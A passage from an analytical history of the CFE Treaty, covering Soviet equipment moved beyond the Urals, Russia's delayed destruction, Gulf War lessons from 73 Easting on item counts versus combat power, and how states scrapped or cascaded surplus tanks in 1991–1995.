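*Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) bound the Soviet Union to cap the disputed forces at the levels in the table. The Soviet Union could keep its naval tanks and guns but had to hold correspondingly fewer elsewhere in the area, so that the total stayed within the treaty's limits. It therefore had to cut a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The 1,701 personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces stayed outside the ceilings under the exemption for internal security.

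Neither side had to give up its reading of Article III, because the drafters wrote of equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which left open whether the treaty limited it. They also closed the loophole for the future with a clause counting all such equipment on land in the area "irrespective of assignment", except for specified cases such as land-based naval aircraft. A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union would now comply with the limits "in practice" (Hansard, 1991).

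Some of the additional cuts were less drastic than they appear from the totals. Of the 1,725 armoured combat vehicles, 753 (44 percent) were MT-LBs, tracked carriers that the Soviet Union could keep because the treaty stopped counting them once workers had replaced some seats with ammunition racks. It had to destroy or convert half of the remaining items inside the area, but it could move the other half east and destroy "an equivalent number" there. It could therefore send a newer tank across the Urals and scrap an old one already there.

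The political pledge covered 14,500 items, about a quarter of what had gone east. The cuts were to come "from among" the treaty-limited types of equipment beyond the Urals, so Moscow could again choose old items that had been there all along. The Soviet government also promised not to use the transferred equipment as a strategic reserve or store it in complete sets for military units. It would store tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery separately, so equipping a division from the depots would take longer.

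Other states had no right to inspect destruction east of the Urals. The Soviet Union promised to announce how many items it would destroy and where, and to leave enough visible evidence to confirm the destruction by satellite. Announcements under the political pledge did not have to name the types of equipment.

### The missed deadline

Russia inherited the promise to destroy the 14,500 items by the end of 1995 but made slow progress. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress in January 1995 that there was "serious concern" about the pace and the evidence. Six weeks before the deadline, the Russian general Dmitri Kharchenko told the treaty's standing committee that Russia could not afford to finish on time and asked for three more years. According to FAS, he said the equipment posed no threat because weather and lack of maintenance had made it effectively useless.

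At their review conference in May 1996, the parties accepted a new Russian statement that set a deadline of 2000 and allowed Russia to leave some of the equipment to be ruined by the weather. Russia would display tanks and armoured vehicles that had stood outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open, and foreign experts could examine them, at their own expense, before they were scrapped. The statement also contained the phrase "on the availability of financial resources". The conference chairman stated for the record that this phrase did not affect other arms control obligations (Overheid.nl, *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation*, 1997).

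Russia had still not destroyed enough tanks as the new deadline approached, so NATO agreed that Russia could temporarily count up to 2,300 armoured combat vehicles in place of tanks, one for one. With that substitution, Russia reached 14,500 items by the review conference of mid-2001, according to Boese in *CFE Review Conference Held; Russian Compliance Urged*. It still had to destroy the 2,300 tanks, and Lachowski (2002) noted in *Conventional arms control* that it was continuing to scrap them. Russia finished destroying the 6,000 tanks seven and a half years late. It announced this on 7 June 2003 and NATO confirmed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

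### Circumvention, distance and rust

NATO regarded the transfers as contrary to the spirit of the negotiations. The Heritage Foundation urged Bush not to sign without a commitment to destroy the equipment. It argued that Moscow had moved most of the equipment within weeks and could bring it back as quickly if the army maintained it. It also rejected the Soviet explanations, arguing that a country that built an average of 3,400 tanks a year could spare some for scrapping, and that the Soviet Union already had 11,500 tanks facing China's 7,500 older ones.

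The charge of circumvention seems justified as far as motive goes, since even the Senate committee, which favoured the treaty, listed avoiding the equipment's destruction among the reasons for the transfers. The committee still thought it would be "tragic folly" to dwell on the loss, and that the only practical alternative would have been to finish the negotiations sooner, before so much equipment had been moved.

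The equipment was less of a military danger than one might expect from the number of items. Any that came back across the Urals would have counted again, so a large return would have broken the ceilings as well as given warning. Even the Heritage Foundation conceded that the weapons might simply rust. Kharchenko was asking for more time and had an obvious interest in calling them useless, but his account has some support. Lunev cites a deputy commander in the Far East who said in 1995 that his troops had so many weapons that they did not need to repair broken ones.

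The argument that the moved equipment rusted is weaker for the 20,800 items that went to eastern units, including 8,000 tanks and 11,200 armoured combat vehicles. The army had taken these to re-equip and reinforce its forces, so it had no need to leave them in a field. They probably strengthened Soviet forces in Asia, which the treaty did not limit. If such a build-up ever threatened the balance in Europe, the other parties' remedy was to withdraw from the treaty under Article XIX.

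## 1991: The Gulf War and the gap between numbers and combat power

The signatories were still arguing about the Soviet figures when some of them fought a war using the kinds of equipment the treaty counted. Iraq had occupied Kuwait in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then attacked on the ground on 24 February 1991, three months after the signing in Paris. Iraq was not a party to the treaty, but its best units had Soviet-designed T-72 tanks. Most of the US Army's tanks were M1A1s, an improved version of the M-1.

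The treaty counted a T-72 and an M1A1 as equal. Lippert uses these two tanks to show what a plain count misses. The M1A1 had thicker armour, a better aiming system and thermal sights, which detect heat and let a crew see through darkness and dust.

Nobody knows exactly how much equipment Iraq had in Kuwait and the neighbouring part of Iraq. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, estimated that about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing. Air attacks had destroyed about 48 percent of the tanks, 30 percent of the armoured troop carriers and just under 60 percent of the artillery. These figures imply that Iraq started with roughly 3,800 tanks and 3,000 other armoured vehicles. That many tanks would have filled almost a fifth of the treaty's ceiling for a whole alliance.

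The coalition had 795,000 troops, of whom 240 died, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a very one-sided victory.

VII Corps, the armoured force that attacked Iraq's elite Republican Guard, did the heaviest fighting. The corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks, 1,224 armoured troop carriers and 285 artillery pieces. It lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire. On those figures, Iraq lost about 70 tanks and carriers for every armoured vehicle the corps lost.

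### The battle of 73 Easting

On the afternoon of 26 February, in a heavy sandstorm, the American 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment met a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna division. They fought on almost featureless desert near a map line called 73 Easting. The regiment was scouting ahead of heavier forces, with orders to find the main Iraqi defences and pin them down. Three of its companies, with 68 armoured vehicles in total, attacked a larger force in prepared positions along a 15-kilometre front.

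Captain H. R. McMaster's troop made contact first, at about 4 p.m. It had nine tanks and 12 Bradleys, which are lightly armoured fighting vehicles. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles. The neighbouring troops joined the attack, and by about 5 p.m. the three had overrun the brigade. They later repelled Iraqi counterattacks. In all, the Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and inflicted about 600 casualties. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one crew member, and American fire apparently destroyed a second vehicle by mistake.

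By an item count, the Iraqis had started with about four tanks for each of McMaster's. The Americans had three technical advantages:

- **Thermal sights.** In the sandstorm, these could extend the range at which an M1A1 crew saw its targets by more than 1,600 metres.
- **Guns.** The M1A1's 120 mm gun fired depleted uranium rounds, which are very dense. Crews saw rounds pass through a bank of sand, through the Iraqi vehicle behind it and out the other side. The regiment's crews hit with 182 of their 215 shots, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres.
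- **Armour.** This probably mattered less here than the sights and guns. Iraqi tank rounds fell near American vehicles but rarely hit them, so the armour had few chances to stop one.

The Iraqis also made serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and the piles barely slowed a tank round and gave away the tanks' positions from thousands of metres away. The Iraqis had laid almost no mines and dug no ditches. Their forward observation posts sent no warning before the Americans destroyed them. Many crews were probably outside their tanks when the attack began, because they had learned from weeks of bombing that vehicles were targets. Some seem to have mistaken the first explosions for another air raid and run to their shelters.

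The Iraqi conscripts near the border mostly put up little fight and surrendered in large numbers, but the Iraqis at 73 Easting fought back. American crews there reported small-arms fire hitting their vehicles, and some Iraqi infantry hid until the attackers had passed and then fired rockets at them from behind. Some critics attributed the easy victory to a lack of Iraqi resistance, but Biddle estimated that between 600 and 2,000 Iraqi tanks resisted during the ground war. Although that range is wide, even 600 tanks might have been expected to do far more damage.

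### Re-running the battle with different tanks and crews

Biddle worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had helped the US Army reconstruct the battle almost minute by minute. Researchers surveyed the battlefield and interviewed participants to build a detailed record of what each vehicle did. Analysts then reran the battle in an Army computer simulation, changing the technology or the quality of the tactics each time.

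Biddle reported eight versions. Two Iraqi mistakes, the poorly prepared positions and the failure to warn the main force, appear in some versions but not others. In the table, "air supremacy" refers to its indirect effect of keeping Iraqi crews out of their tanks.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American advance | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Both | Skilled | 2 |
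| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | Skilled | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | Skilled | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Skilled | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | Skilled | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | Skilled | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Both | Skilled | 40 |
| As in the real battle | Both | Strung out | More than 25 |

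Correcting both Iraqi mistakes had the largest effect. American losses rose from two vehicles to almost 50, more than 70 percent of the force, while Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The Americans still had their thermal sights, but these were much less useful because a properly dug-in tank can stay below ground level until its crew sees a target. The Americans could see a long way through the sandstorm but had nothing to shoot at until they were close enough for the Iraqis to see them too.

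Correcting only one mistake would have helped the Iraqis very little. If they had dug in but received no warning, the Americans could still have destroyed tanks whose crews were elsewhere. If they had received warning but stayed behind piles of sand, the Americans could still have destroyed their tanks from beyond Iraqi range. Biddle concluded that advanced technology had made mistakes much more damaging but gave far less advantage against a defender who made few of them.

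These results are a problem for a quality-weighted index, because its scores are fixed. Removing the thermal sights raised American losses by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes, and by 37 when the Iraqis had warning but were still poorly dug in. The value of the sights therefore depended on what the Iraqis did, and no single score for an M1A1 could be right in both cases.

The simulation is limited to one battle, fought on flat ground in a sandstorm, where thermal sights were especially useful. The improved Iraqi force was also much better than one that had only learned to dig in. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997), a reply to critics, explains that the program gave both sides American-level skills except for the mistakes the analysts put in. With neither mistake included, the Americans were in effect fighting equally skilled crews with weaker tanks but greater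 numbers and the advantage of defending.

Training exercises also showed that having the better tank was not enough to win. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, units with M1A1s had fought hundreds of mock battles against an opposing force that simulated T-72s, and the opposing force almost always won. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the opposing force trains there permanently and knows the ground.

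### The dispute over what caused the result

Daryl Press replied to Biddle in the journal *International Security* in 1997. By Biddle's account, Press argued that the coalition had more advantages than it needed, because either its technology or its superior skill would have been enough without the other.

Press used two battles to make his case. At Burqan, in Kuwait, US Marines without the Army's most advanced equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Press took this as evidence that skill was enough. At Wadi al-Batin, the Iraqis fought at short range, where thermal sights mattered less, and still lost badly. Press thought this showed that the M1A1's armour made it almost invulnerable, however skilled its opponents were.

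Biddle objected to both examples. The Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s fired from close range and scored between four and 11 hits, so the Iraqis showed little skill. They still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour was thinner.

The two men also differed because Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition lost so few people, and Press why it won so decisively. Biddle's account seems stronger on the first question, because Israel had much better crews than its opponents in 1967 and still lost soldiers at more than ten times the coalition's rate. But Press's question is closer to the purpose of the CFE Treaty, which was meant to prevent a successful attack. A government worried about invasion cares more about whether the attacker would win than about how many soldiers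 it would lose.

Both explanations imply that an item count could be badly misleading, but they differ on how much an index would help. If Press is right, an index could identify an army whose equipment was good enough to win by itself, but it would miss one that could win with older equipment because its soldiers were better. If Biddle is right, an index has the further problem that the score each piece of equipment deserves depends on the skill of the soldiers using it.

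Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts proposed a third explanation, which they called "situation awareness". The term usually means how well soldiers and commanders know where friendly and enemy forces are. An item count does not measure this. An index might score a tank higher for its sights, but it would probably miss much of the contribution from reconnaissance and command systems, which the treaty did not count.

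The case for air power came mainly from another critic, Thomas Keaney, whom Biddle read as implying that air technology was the most important cause. The treaty limited combat aircraft, and an index could score them, but both methods treat aircraft and tanks as separate items to add up. In the Gulf, aircraft also reduced the combat value of tanks they didn't destroy. Bombing destroyed less than 24 percent of the Republican Guard's tanks, according to Biddle, but it also drove crews out of many of the surviving tanks, which either method would count the same as tanks with crews.

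### How the Budget Office scored the treaty

The Congressional Budget Office used an index to judge NATO's proposals in 1990 and applied the same methods to the signed treaty early in 1991. Its update appears in the published record after *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences*, a statement by Woolsey, the departing chief American negotiator.

For ground forces, the Office multiplied the Army's index score for each weapon by a weight for its type, such as 94 for a tank in defence or 30 for an armoured personnel carrier. It then added up the results for each side and divided one side's total by the other's.

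The ground ratios below are for central Europe after 90 days of mobilisation, including reinforcements from outside the region. The air ratios cover the area from the Atlantic to the Urals and use a separate scoring system. Ratios above 1 favour the Warsaw Pact or the Soviet Union, and those below 1 favour NATO.

| Situation | Forces compared | Ground | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Pact / NATO | 1.5 | 1.1 |
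| After the Pact's unilateral cuts and German unification | Pact / NATO | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| After the unilateral cuts and the Pact's dissolution | Soviet Union / NATO | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| After the treaty's reductions | Soviet Union / NATO | 0.6 | 0.8 |

On the ground, a Pact advantage of 1.5 to 1 therefore became a NATO advantage of about 1.7 to 1. The 1988 figure of 1.5 is slightly lower than the 1.6 in the Office's 1990 paper, which measured the balance after 75 days of mobilisation.

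The ratio fell by 0.9 points, from 1.5 to 0.6, and more than half of that drop came from causes other than the treaty's reductions. The Pact's unilateral cuts and the loss of East Germany lowered the ratio to 1.2. Leaving out the Soviet Union's remaining allies lowered it to 1.0, so NATO had reached rough parity before the treaty's reductions began. Those reductions then lowered it to 0.6.

The table does not separate the effects of the unilateral cuts from those of German unification, but the Congressional Budget Office's 1990 paper gives a clearer estimate of the allies' contribution. Using 1988 forces, it put the ratio to NATO at 1.6 for the whole Pact and 1.2 for the Soviet Union alone. Losing its allies would therefore have reduced the strength available to Moscow against NATO by about a quarter, even without any cuts.

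It is harder to say how much of this advantage came from the quality of NATO's weapons. The 1991 update lists NATO's "historical edge in the quality of its weapons" as one source but gives no separate figure for it. As a rough check, the treaty's limits on any one country allowed the Soviet Union about two-thirds as many ground weapons as NATO by simple count (0.67). The scored ratio of 0.6 is only a little lower, and some of the difference could come from American reinforcements, which the treaty did not limit.

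The 1990 paper also examined NATO's proposal for equal ceilings, assuming that the whole Pact would still fight together. NATO would have been ahead at most stages before full mobilisation, partly because of its better weapons and partly because Soviet units needed time to prepare and travel. At full mobilisation, roughly equal numbers of weapons produced a scored ratio of 1.0 for ground forces. Most of the shift in the ground balance therefore seems to have come from changes in the number of weapons and the number of countries on each side, with quality making only a small difference.

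### What the scores would have missed in the Gulf

Quality had a small effect partly because of how the index worked. The Budget Office scored the M1A1 at 1.34 on the Army's scale, where an M60A1 scored 1.00. It also published the calculation for a sample division with 300 tanks, along with artillery, infantry vehicles and other weapons. If all 300 tanks were M60A1s, replacing them with M1A1s would raise the division's total score by only about 8 percent.

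The same scores would have been a poor guide to 73 Easting. McMaster's nine tanks would have been worth about 12 points. Even if a T-72 was worth no more than an M60A1, the 37 T-72s that his troop hit would have been worth 37 points, about three times as much. An M1A1 would have needed a score above 4 to make the two sides' tank totals equal. This comparison leaves out the Bradleys and the other Iraqi vehicles.

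The Marines' experience suggests that the low American losses can't be explained just by the Army having scored the M1A1 too low. If they could, the Marines should have suffered much more than they did, because their two divisions fought mainly with M60A1s. The M60A1 was the tank that defined a score of 1.00, and it had no thermal sights, 120 mm gun or advanced armour. The Marines nevertheless lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its M1A1s, against opposition that included Iraqi armoured and mechanised divisions that fought back, according to Biddle. They did have the same air supremacy as the Army, and they may have faced easier opponents overall.

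The Marines and the Army had training in common, which the index left out. The Budget Office asked whether an American reservist should count as much as two Soviet reservists, or one and a half, and said that any answer would be subjective. It also warned that leaving out training and supply might make NATO look weaker than it was, since NATO spent more on both.

Biddle found that every forecast published before the war had overestimated the coalition's casualties, the closest by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten. Most methods of judging military strength at the time focused on the number of weapons and their technical characteristics, so they already went beyond a plain count.

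The war is therefore strong evidence that equal counts can hide very large differences in fighting power, but much weaker evidence that a treaty should have used scores instead. Scores would have rated an M1A1 above a T-72, but they would have missed much of the reason the difference mattered so much in 1991. A score for training would have been even harder to negotiate than a score for tanks, because inspectors can measure a gun but would have had to judge how well a foreign army dug its positions and whether its scouts would use the radio.

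Equal ceilings were a way to remove the Pact's advantage in numbers, and were never supposed to guarantee equal strength. In *Analysis and the CFE Treaty*, Davis (1991) described for the Senate how RAND, an American research organisation, had studied the negotiations. An earlier RAND study had urged NATO to insist on equal ceilings because these would force the Pact to make much larger cuts, and NATO's ministers adopted that approach. But Davis and his colleagues had also warned in 1989 that "parity is no panacea", since many defenders had lost wars against forces no larger than their own. In their war games, small changes in assumptions often changed the outcome drastically.

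Soviet officers could have used the war as an argument against the treaty, because the Soviet Union was about to give up its advantage in numbers just as American forces were destroying Soviet-designed tanks with very few losses. It is unclear whether any did, and the General Staff's known resistance that spring was about the dispute over naval units.

The argument would have had some force, but also two weaknesses. Soviet crews might have fought better than Iraqi crews did, and Biddle's simulations suggest that better soldiers could have inflicted heavy losses with the same tanks. The treaty also left Moscow free to respond by improving its training and replacing older tanks with better ones.

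## 1992–1995: Scrapping the oldest equipment to meet the ceilings

The treaty gave each state until November 1995 to meet its ceilings and let it choose which weapons to give up. Inspectors checked that workers had destroyed a tank properly, but they had no say in whether it was a T-34 from the Second World War or a much newer T-80.

### Holdings and liabilities

The signatories declared their holdings in November 1990 and exchanged corrected figures in February 1991. The table uses the corrected figures, which Koulik and Kokoski give for each country. A country's reduction liability was the amount by which its holdings exceeded its national maximum, and the "to remove" columns show the totals of these amounts.

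| Category | NATO held | NATO to remove | Eastern group held | Eastern group to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 24,366 | 5,480 | 31,713 | 11,713 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 34,228 | 7,511 | 41,832 | 11,832 |
| Artillery | 20,744 | 2,646 | 24,754 | 4,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,708 | 118 | 8,368 | 1,638 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,594 | 114 | 1,662 | 0 |
| Total | 86,640 | 15,869 | 108,329 | 29,937 |

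In each group, one country had about two-thirds of the liability. The Soviet Union had to remove 19,689 items, not counting the extra cuts it accepted in June 1991 to settle the dispute over naval units. Germany had to remove 10,323, mainly because it had taken over East Germany's equipment.

NATO as a whole was 4,228 armoured combat vehicles above its ceiling of 30,000, but its members had to cut 7,511 in total. Each country with a surplus had to come down to its own maximum, while others, such as Turkey and Greece, had room to add vehicles.

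The deadlines for completing 25, 60 and 100 percent of the cuts applied to each category separately. Poland, with 1,120 surplus tanks, therefore had to remove at least 280 by mid-November 1993, a total of at least 672 by mid-November 1994 and the rest by mid-November 1995. It could not delay its tank cuts by scrapping extra artillery, but it could choose which tanks to scrap first.

### Why the worst items go first

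Suppose a state has 600 old tanks, each scored at 0.5 on an index, and 400 new ones, each scored at 1.0. The state accepts a ceiling of 700 tanks, so it has to remove 300.

| Situation | Old tanks | New tanks | Total tanks | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 700 |
| After scrapping 300 new tanks | 600 | 100 | 700 | 400 |
| After scrapping 300 old tanks | 300 | 400 | 700 | 550 |
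| After also replacing the other 300 old tanks | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

Every scrapped tank counts equally toward meeting the ceiling, so the state loses least by scrapping old ones. The number of tanks then falls by 30 percent, but the score falls by only 21 percent. If the state later replaces its other 300 old tanks with new ones, the score returns to 700 without exceeding the ceiling.

If the limit applied to the score instead, a 30 percent cut would set the maximum at 490. The state might still scrap old tanks, but each one would lower its score by only half a point, so it would have to scrap 420 of them.

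With these quantities, a new tank must score at least twice as high as an old one for the total to return to its starting level. The gap in the US Army's index was much smaller, with the M60A1 at 1.00 and the M1A1 at 1.34. Using those scores, scrapping 300 old tanks would lower the total by 26 percent, and replacing the remaining old tanks with new ones would still leave it 17 percent below where it started.

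The same reasoning applies to weapons in poor condition or in storage. In its 1991 update, the Congressional Budget Office pointed out that the United States could comply without disbanding any units by giving up equipment it kept in Europe to replace wartime losses.

### Which models the states destroyed

American reductions fit the example closely. *On-site inspections under the CFE treaty* (Harahan and Kuhn 1996), the US inspection agency's own history, reports that contractors cut up 632 surplus M-47 tanks at Buccino in Italy and destroyed another seven, along with four M-44 howitzers, at an Army depot in Germany. The M-47 dated from the early 1950s, several generations before the M-1.

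The United States could have met its ceiling without destroying these tanks, according to the US Congress's audit agency, GAO (1993). It had 1,898 tanks too many and gave 1,993 to its allies. The Defense Department had already hired a contractor to destroy the old tanks, and on legal advice it paid an extra $1 million to get the work finished by the first deadline, so that nobody could question American compliance.

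Germany chose which equipment to remove mainly by compatibility. Its defence minister decided that most of the East German equipment did not suit the federal forces, which had used weapons built to NATO standards since the 1950s. Unification had given Germany the largest liability in NATO, but also most of the equipment it needed to meet it. The Congressional Budget Office put the East German stock at about 2,300 tanks, 6,500 armoured combat vehicles, 2,200 artillery pieces and 400 combat aircraft. In total, that was slightly more than Germany's whole liability, although Germany still had to find about 500 more tanks to remove.

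The evidence for eastern Europe comes from individual inspections. Harahan and Kuhn describe American teams checking 43 T-55 tanks in Poland in October 1992 and 29 more in the Czech Republic in March 1994. In Slovakia, the teams examined OT-62 and OT-64 armoured personnel carriers. These cases fit the pattern of scrapping the oldest equipment, but they are too few to show what share of the destroyed tanks were old models.

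In March 1993 an American team in Hungary inspected 53 items awaiting destruction, including 18 T-34 tanks with no breech blocks. The breech block seals the rear of the gun, which cannot fire without it. The Hungarians showed documents recording that technicians had destroyed 86 breech blocks in July 1989, more than a year before the treaty was signed. The team leader accepted the explanation, so Hungary could count the 18 tanks as removed even though their guns already couldn't fire.

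Declaring tanks that could not fight did not let Hungary keep more good ones, because its maximum was 835 either way. But including them in the 1,345 tanks it declared made its reduction to 835 look larger than it was.

Some states had to cut so much that they couldn't give up only their worst equipment. Romania had to remove 52 percent of its tanks and 61 percent of its artillery. It could still start with the oldest, but it was much less able to spare the rest.

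### Torches, wrecking balls and conversion

The rules for destroying a tank were the same for every model. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* allowed four methods: cutting, explosives, crushing and smashing. Most states used cutting torches. For a tank, workers had to:

- remove the turret and disable the breech by welding or cutting it;
- cut through the gun barrel no more than 100 mm from the breech;
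- cut one of the pivots that hold the gun in the turret;
- cut two sections out of the ring on which the turret sits;
- cut away the parts of the hull that hold the final drives, which turn the tracks.

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* explains that the procedures for scrapping a tank were meant to remove its firepower, mobility and armour protection. States could keep many other parts of the equipment they scrapped, including radios and aircraft wings.

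Poland smashed much of its equipment with an eight-ton wrecking ball. The protocol required the ball to crack the hull in at least three places and the turret in at least one. Polish technicians placed each vehicle on a pad made of a patented material, because three or four blows would have broken an ordinary surface. NATO countries tested explosives with poor results. Crushing heated metal worked but was too expensive.

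States had several alternatives to destroying equipment, most of which had quotas. The percentages below are shares of a state's maximum permitted holdings, as notified at signature.

| Alternative | Equipment | Limit for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to civilian use | Tanks | 5.7%, up to 750, or 150 if greater |
| Conversion to civilian use | Armoured combat vehicles | 15%, up to 3,000, or 150 if greater |
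| Static display | All categories | 1%, or eight items if greater |
| Ground targets | Tanks and armoured combat vehicles | 2.5% of each |
| Ground targets | Self-propelled artillery | 50 |
| Ground training aids | Aircraft and helicopters | 5% of each |
| Target drones | Combat aircraft | 200 |
| Accidental loss | All categories | 1.5% |

Poland could have accounted for about 235 of its 1,120 surplus tanks by using every alternative in full, but it would still have had to destroy or transfer the other 885.

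The Soviet Union was the main supporter of conversion. The percentages would have allowed it to convert 749 tanks and 3,000 armoured combat vehicles, almost exactly the upper limits, which suggests that the negotiators wrote the quotas with Soviet forces in mind. The permitted uses included bulldozers, cranes, fire-fighting vehicles and icebreaking tractors. A vehicle no longer counted towards the ceiling once workers had partly destroyed it, even if they had not finished converting it. If the state then abandoned the conversion, it had to destroy the vehicle.

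States could also take some trainers and general-purpose attack helicopters out of the count by removing their weapon systems and letting inspectors check the result. No more than 130 of the 550 trainers could be MiG-25Us, the training version of a Soviet interceptor.

Inspectors could attend every reduction, and the owner could not refuse them. They usually recorded serial numbers at the start and returned to check the remains. A tank could arrive without an engine, but its hull, turret and gun had to be assembled so that a state could not present parts from wrecks as extra tanks.

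Poland presented its 43 T-55s in pieces, arguing that they were easier to transport and smash that way. The American team leader recorded an objection, and Poland later changed its practice. American teams recorded only four such objections in 110 missions. GAO describes a more serious case in which a country reported destroying 60 tanks but properly showed inspectors the remains of only 39.

Destruction was expensive for some states. Wallner put Germany's costs at more than 100 million marks, even though Germany met a substantial part of its liability by selling or giving weapons to allies. Belarus stopped destroying equipment in February 1995, saying it could not afford to continue and would rather sell its surplus tanks. It resumed in October, after Germany had assured it of financial support and the first technical help had arrived.

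### Totals and shortfalls

The eastern countries started slowly. By June 1994 they had removed about 13,300 items, including 4,409 tanks, according to figures a British minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1994). By the end of March 1995, NATO countries had completed 90 percent of their cuts, and the eastern countries had completed 70 percent.

Harahan and Kuhn give a total of 50,170 items by the November 1995 deadline, including more than 19,200 tanks, and say that this exceeded the requirement. Wallner gives a total of 47,424, which he describes as 95 percent of the requirement. His figures imply a requirement of about 49,900, so the two accounts differ over whether the parties as a whole narrowly met or narrowly missed it. Both groups were below their overall ceilings in every category. By the May 1996 review conference, the parties had reported a total of more than 58,000.

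Six states missed their individual targets: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Belarus, Ukraine and Russia. This was partly because the successor states had trouble dividing up the Soviet reduction liability. They had agreed on national ceilings at Tashkent in May 1992, but the liabilities they declared that December fell 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles short of the Soviet total, according to FAS. By November 1994 the gap had narrowed to 539 for tanks but grown to 1,394 for armoured combat vehicles.

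Much of the missing equipment was in the Caucasus. Armed groups outside government control held some of it, and departing Russian troops had left behind vehicles fit only for scrap. The new governments were reluctant to declare these wrecks because each one would have added to the number they had to destroy.

Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war with each other, wanted credit for equipment lost in battle. The treaty had no provision for this, although it let states count equipment destroyed in accidents towards their liability, within the 1.5 percent quota. The distinction had a practical basis, because a state claiming an accident had to report it within seven days and supply evidence within 90, while inspectors could not safely check losses in the war zone. At the deadline, Azerbaijan still had 615 more armoured combat vehicles than the Tashkent agreement allowed.

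### Cuts that the treaty did not require

Harahan and Kuhn warn against crediting the treaty with all of the decline. Between July 1992 and November 1995, declared holdings in the area fell by 64,854 items, considerably more than the parties reported removing under the treaty's procedures. American holdings fell by 8,128, from 12,846 to 4,718, although the treaty originally required the United States to cut only 2,382. The United States was shrinking its forces after the Cold War and had sent many units from Europe to the Gulf. Russia, Poland and Ukraine also cut further than they had to because they were short of money.

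By the deadline, NATO countries held 14,156 tanks in the area, well below their ceiling of 20,000. Most of them could have kept more old tanks. This makes it hard to tell how much the item count influenced which models they scrapped, since an army with a shrinking budget also tends to retire its oldest equipment first. The treaty had a clearer effect on surplus weapons that stayed in the area, because a state could not simply store them in a depot for later use.

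## 1991–1995: Passing newer equipment to allies and other countries

A NATO country with too many tanks could give some to an ally instead of destroying them, and the ally then destroyed older tanks in their place. NATO called this cascading. Its defence ministers endorsed a plan for it in December 1990. The transfers began in 1992 and were largely complete by the end of 1993.

### How the duty to destroy moved to the ally

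Cascading worked in four steps:

1. A donor held more tanks than its national maximum, so it had a reduction liability.
2. It gave surplus tanks to another member of its group, and its liability fell by the number it gave.
3. The recipient notified the other parties. If it had room under its own maximum, it simply reported higher holdings. If it had no room, it accepted an equal increase in its own reduction liability.
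4. A recipient without room then destroyed as many tanks as it had received, at its own cost, and could choose its oldest.

Suppose a donor has 1,000 newer tanks but is allowed at most 700. Its ally has 500 old tanks and is allowed at most 500. Each newer tank scores 1.0 on an index, and each old one scores 0.5.

| Situation | Donor's tanks | Ally's tanks | Tanks destroyed | Alliance's total score |
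|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 newer | 500 old | 0 | 1,250 |
| Donor scraps its surplus | 700 newer | 500 old | 300 | 950 |
| Donor gives its surplus to the ally | 700 newer | 300 newer, 200 old | 300 | 1,100 |
| Same gift, but the ally's maximum is 800 | 700 newer | 300 newer, 500 old | 0 | 1,250 |

If the donor scraps its surplus tanks, the alliance loses 300 points. If it gives them to the ally instead, the alliance destroys the same number of tanks but loses only 150 points. The ally still has 500 tanks, but its score rises from 250 to 400. If the ally has room under its limit for all the transferred tanks, neither country has to destroy any.

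The saving depends on the treaty limiting the number of items. If it had capped total scores instead, the ally would have had to scrap two old tanks for every newer one it accepted, and the alliance would have ended up at 950 points either way.

The tanks that donors passed on were newer only than the ones they replaced. Koulik and Kokoski list M-60 and Leopard 1 tanks, M-113 personnel carriers and 155 mm artillery in NATO's plan. Germany planned to keep 1,712 of its 2,124 Leopard 2s but only 672 of its 2,054 older Leopard 1s, according to *Coping with Surplus Weapons* (Bowers, Laurance and colleagues, 1995). Donors were therefore passing on their middle generation of tanks, and the recipients could scrap the generation before that.

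The United States could meet its whole liability by cascading, for armoured vehicles and artillery as well as tanks. It had 375 armoured combat vehicles and 109 artillery pieces too many, and it gave away 636 vehicles and 180 artillery pieces. According to *Inspections and Verification*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report, the United States had to finish the transfers within 16 months of the treaty's entry into force to avoid destroying any equipment.

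The United States gave away more equipment than it had to in all three categories, so meeting the ceilings cannot have been its only aim. *Transfer of Certain CFE Treaty-Limited Equipment to NATO Members*, which Congress passed in December 1991, lists the purposes as enhancing NATO's forces, making their equipment more compatible and sharing the burden of defence better. Under *22 USC 2799b*, the president could give the weapons away free, but only if they had been in the treaty's area when it was signed and American forces there no longer needed them.

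### Who gave what to whom

The table shows the final transfers. Each cell gives tanks, then armoured combat vehicles, then artillery pieces.

| Recipient | From the United States | From Germany | From the Netherlands | From Italy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 932 / 250 / 72 | 85 / 187 / 131 | – | 0 / 97 / 0 | 1,017 / 534 / 203 |
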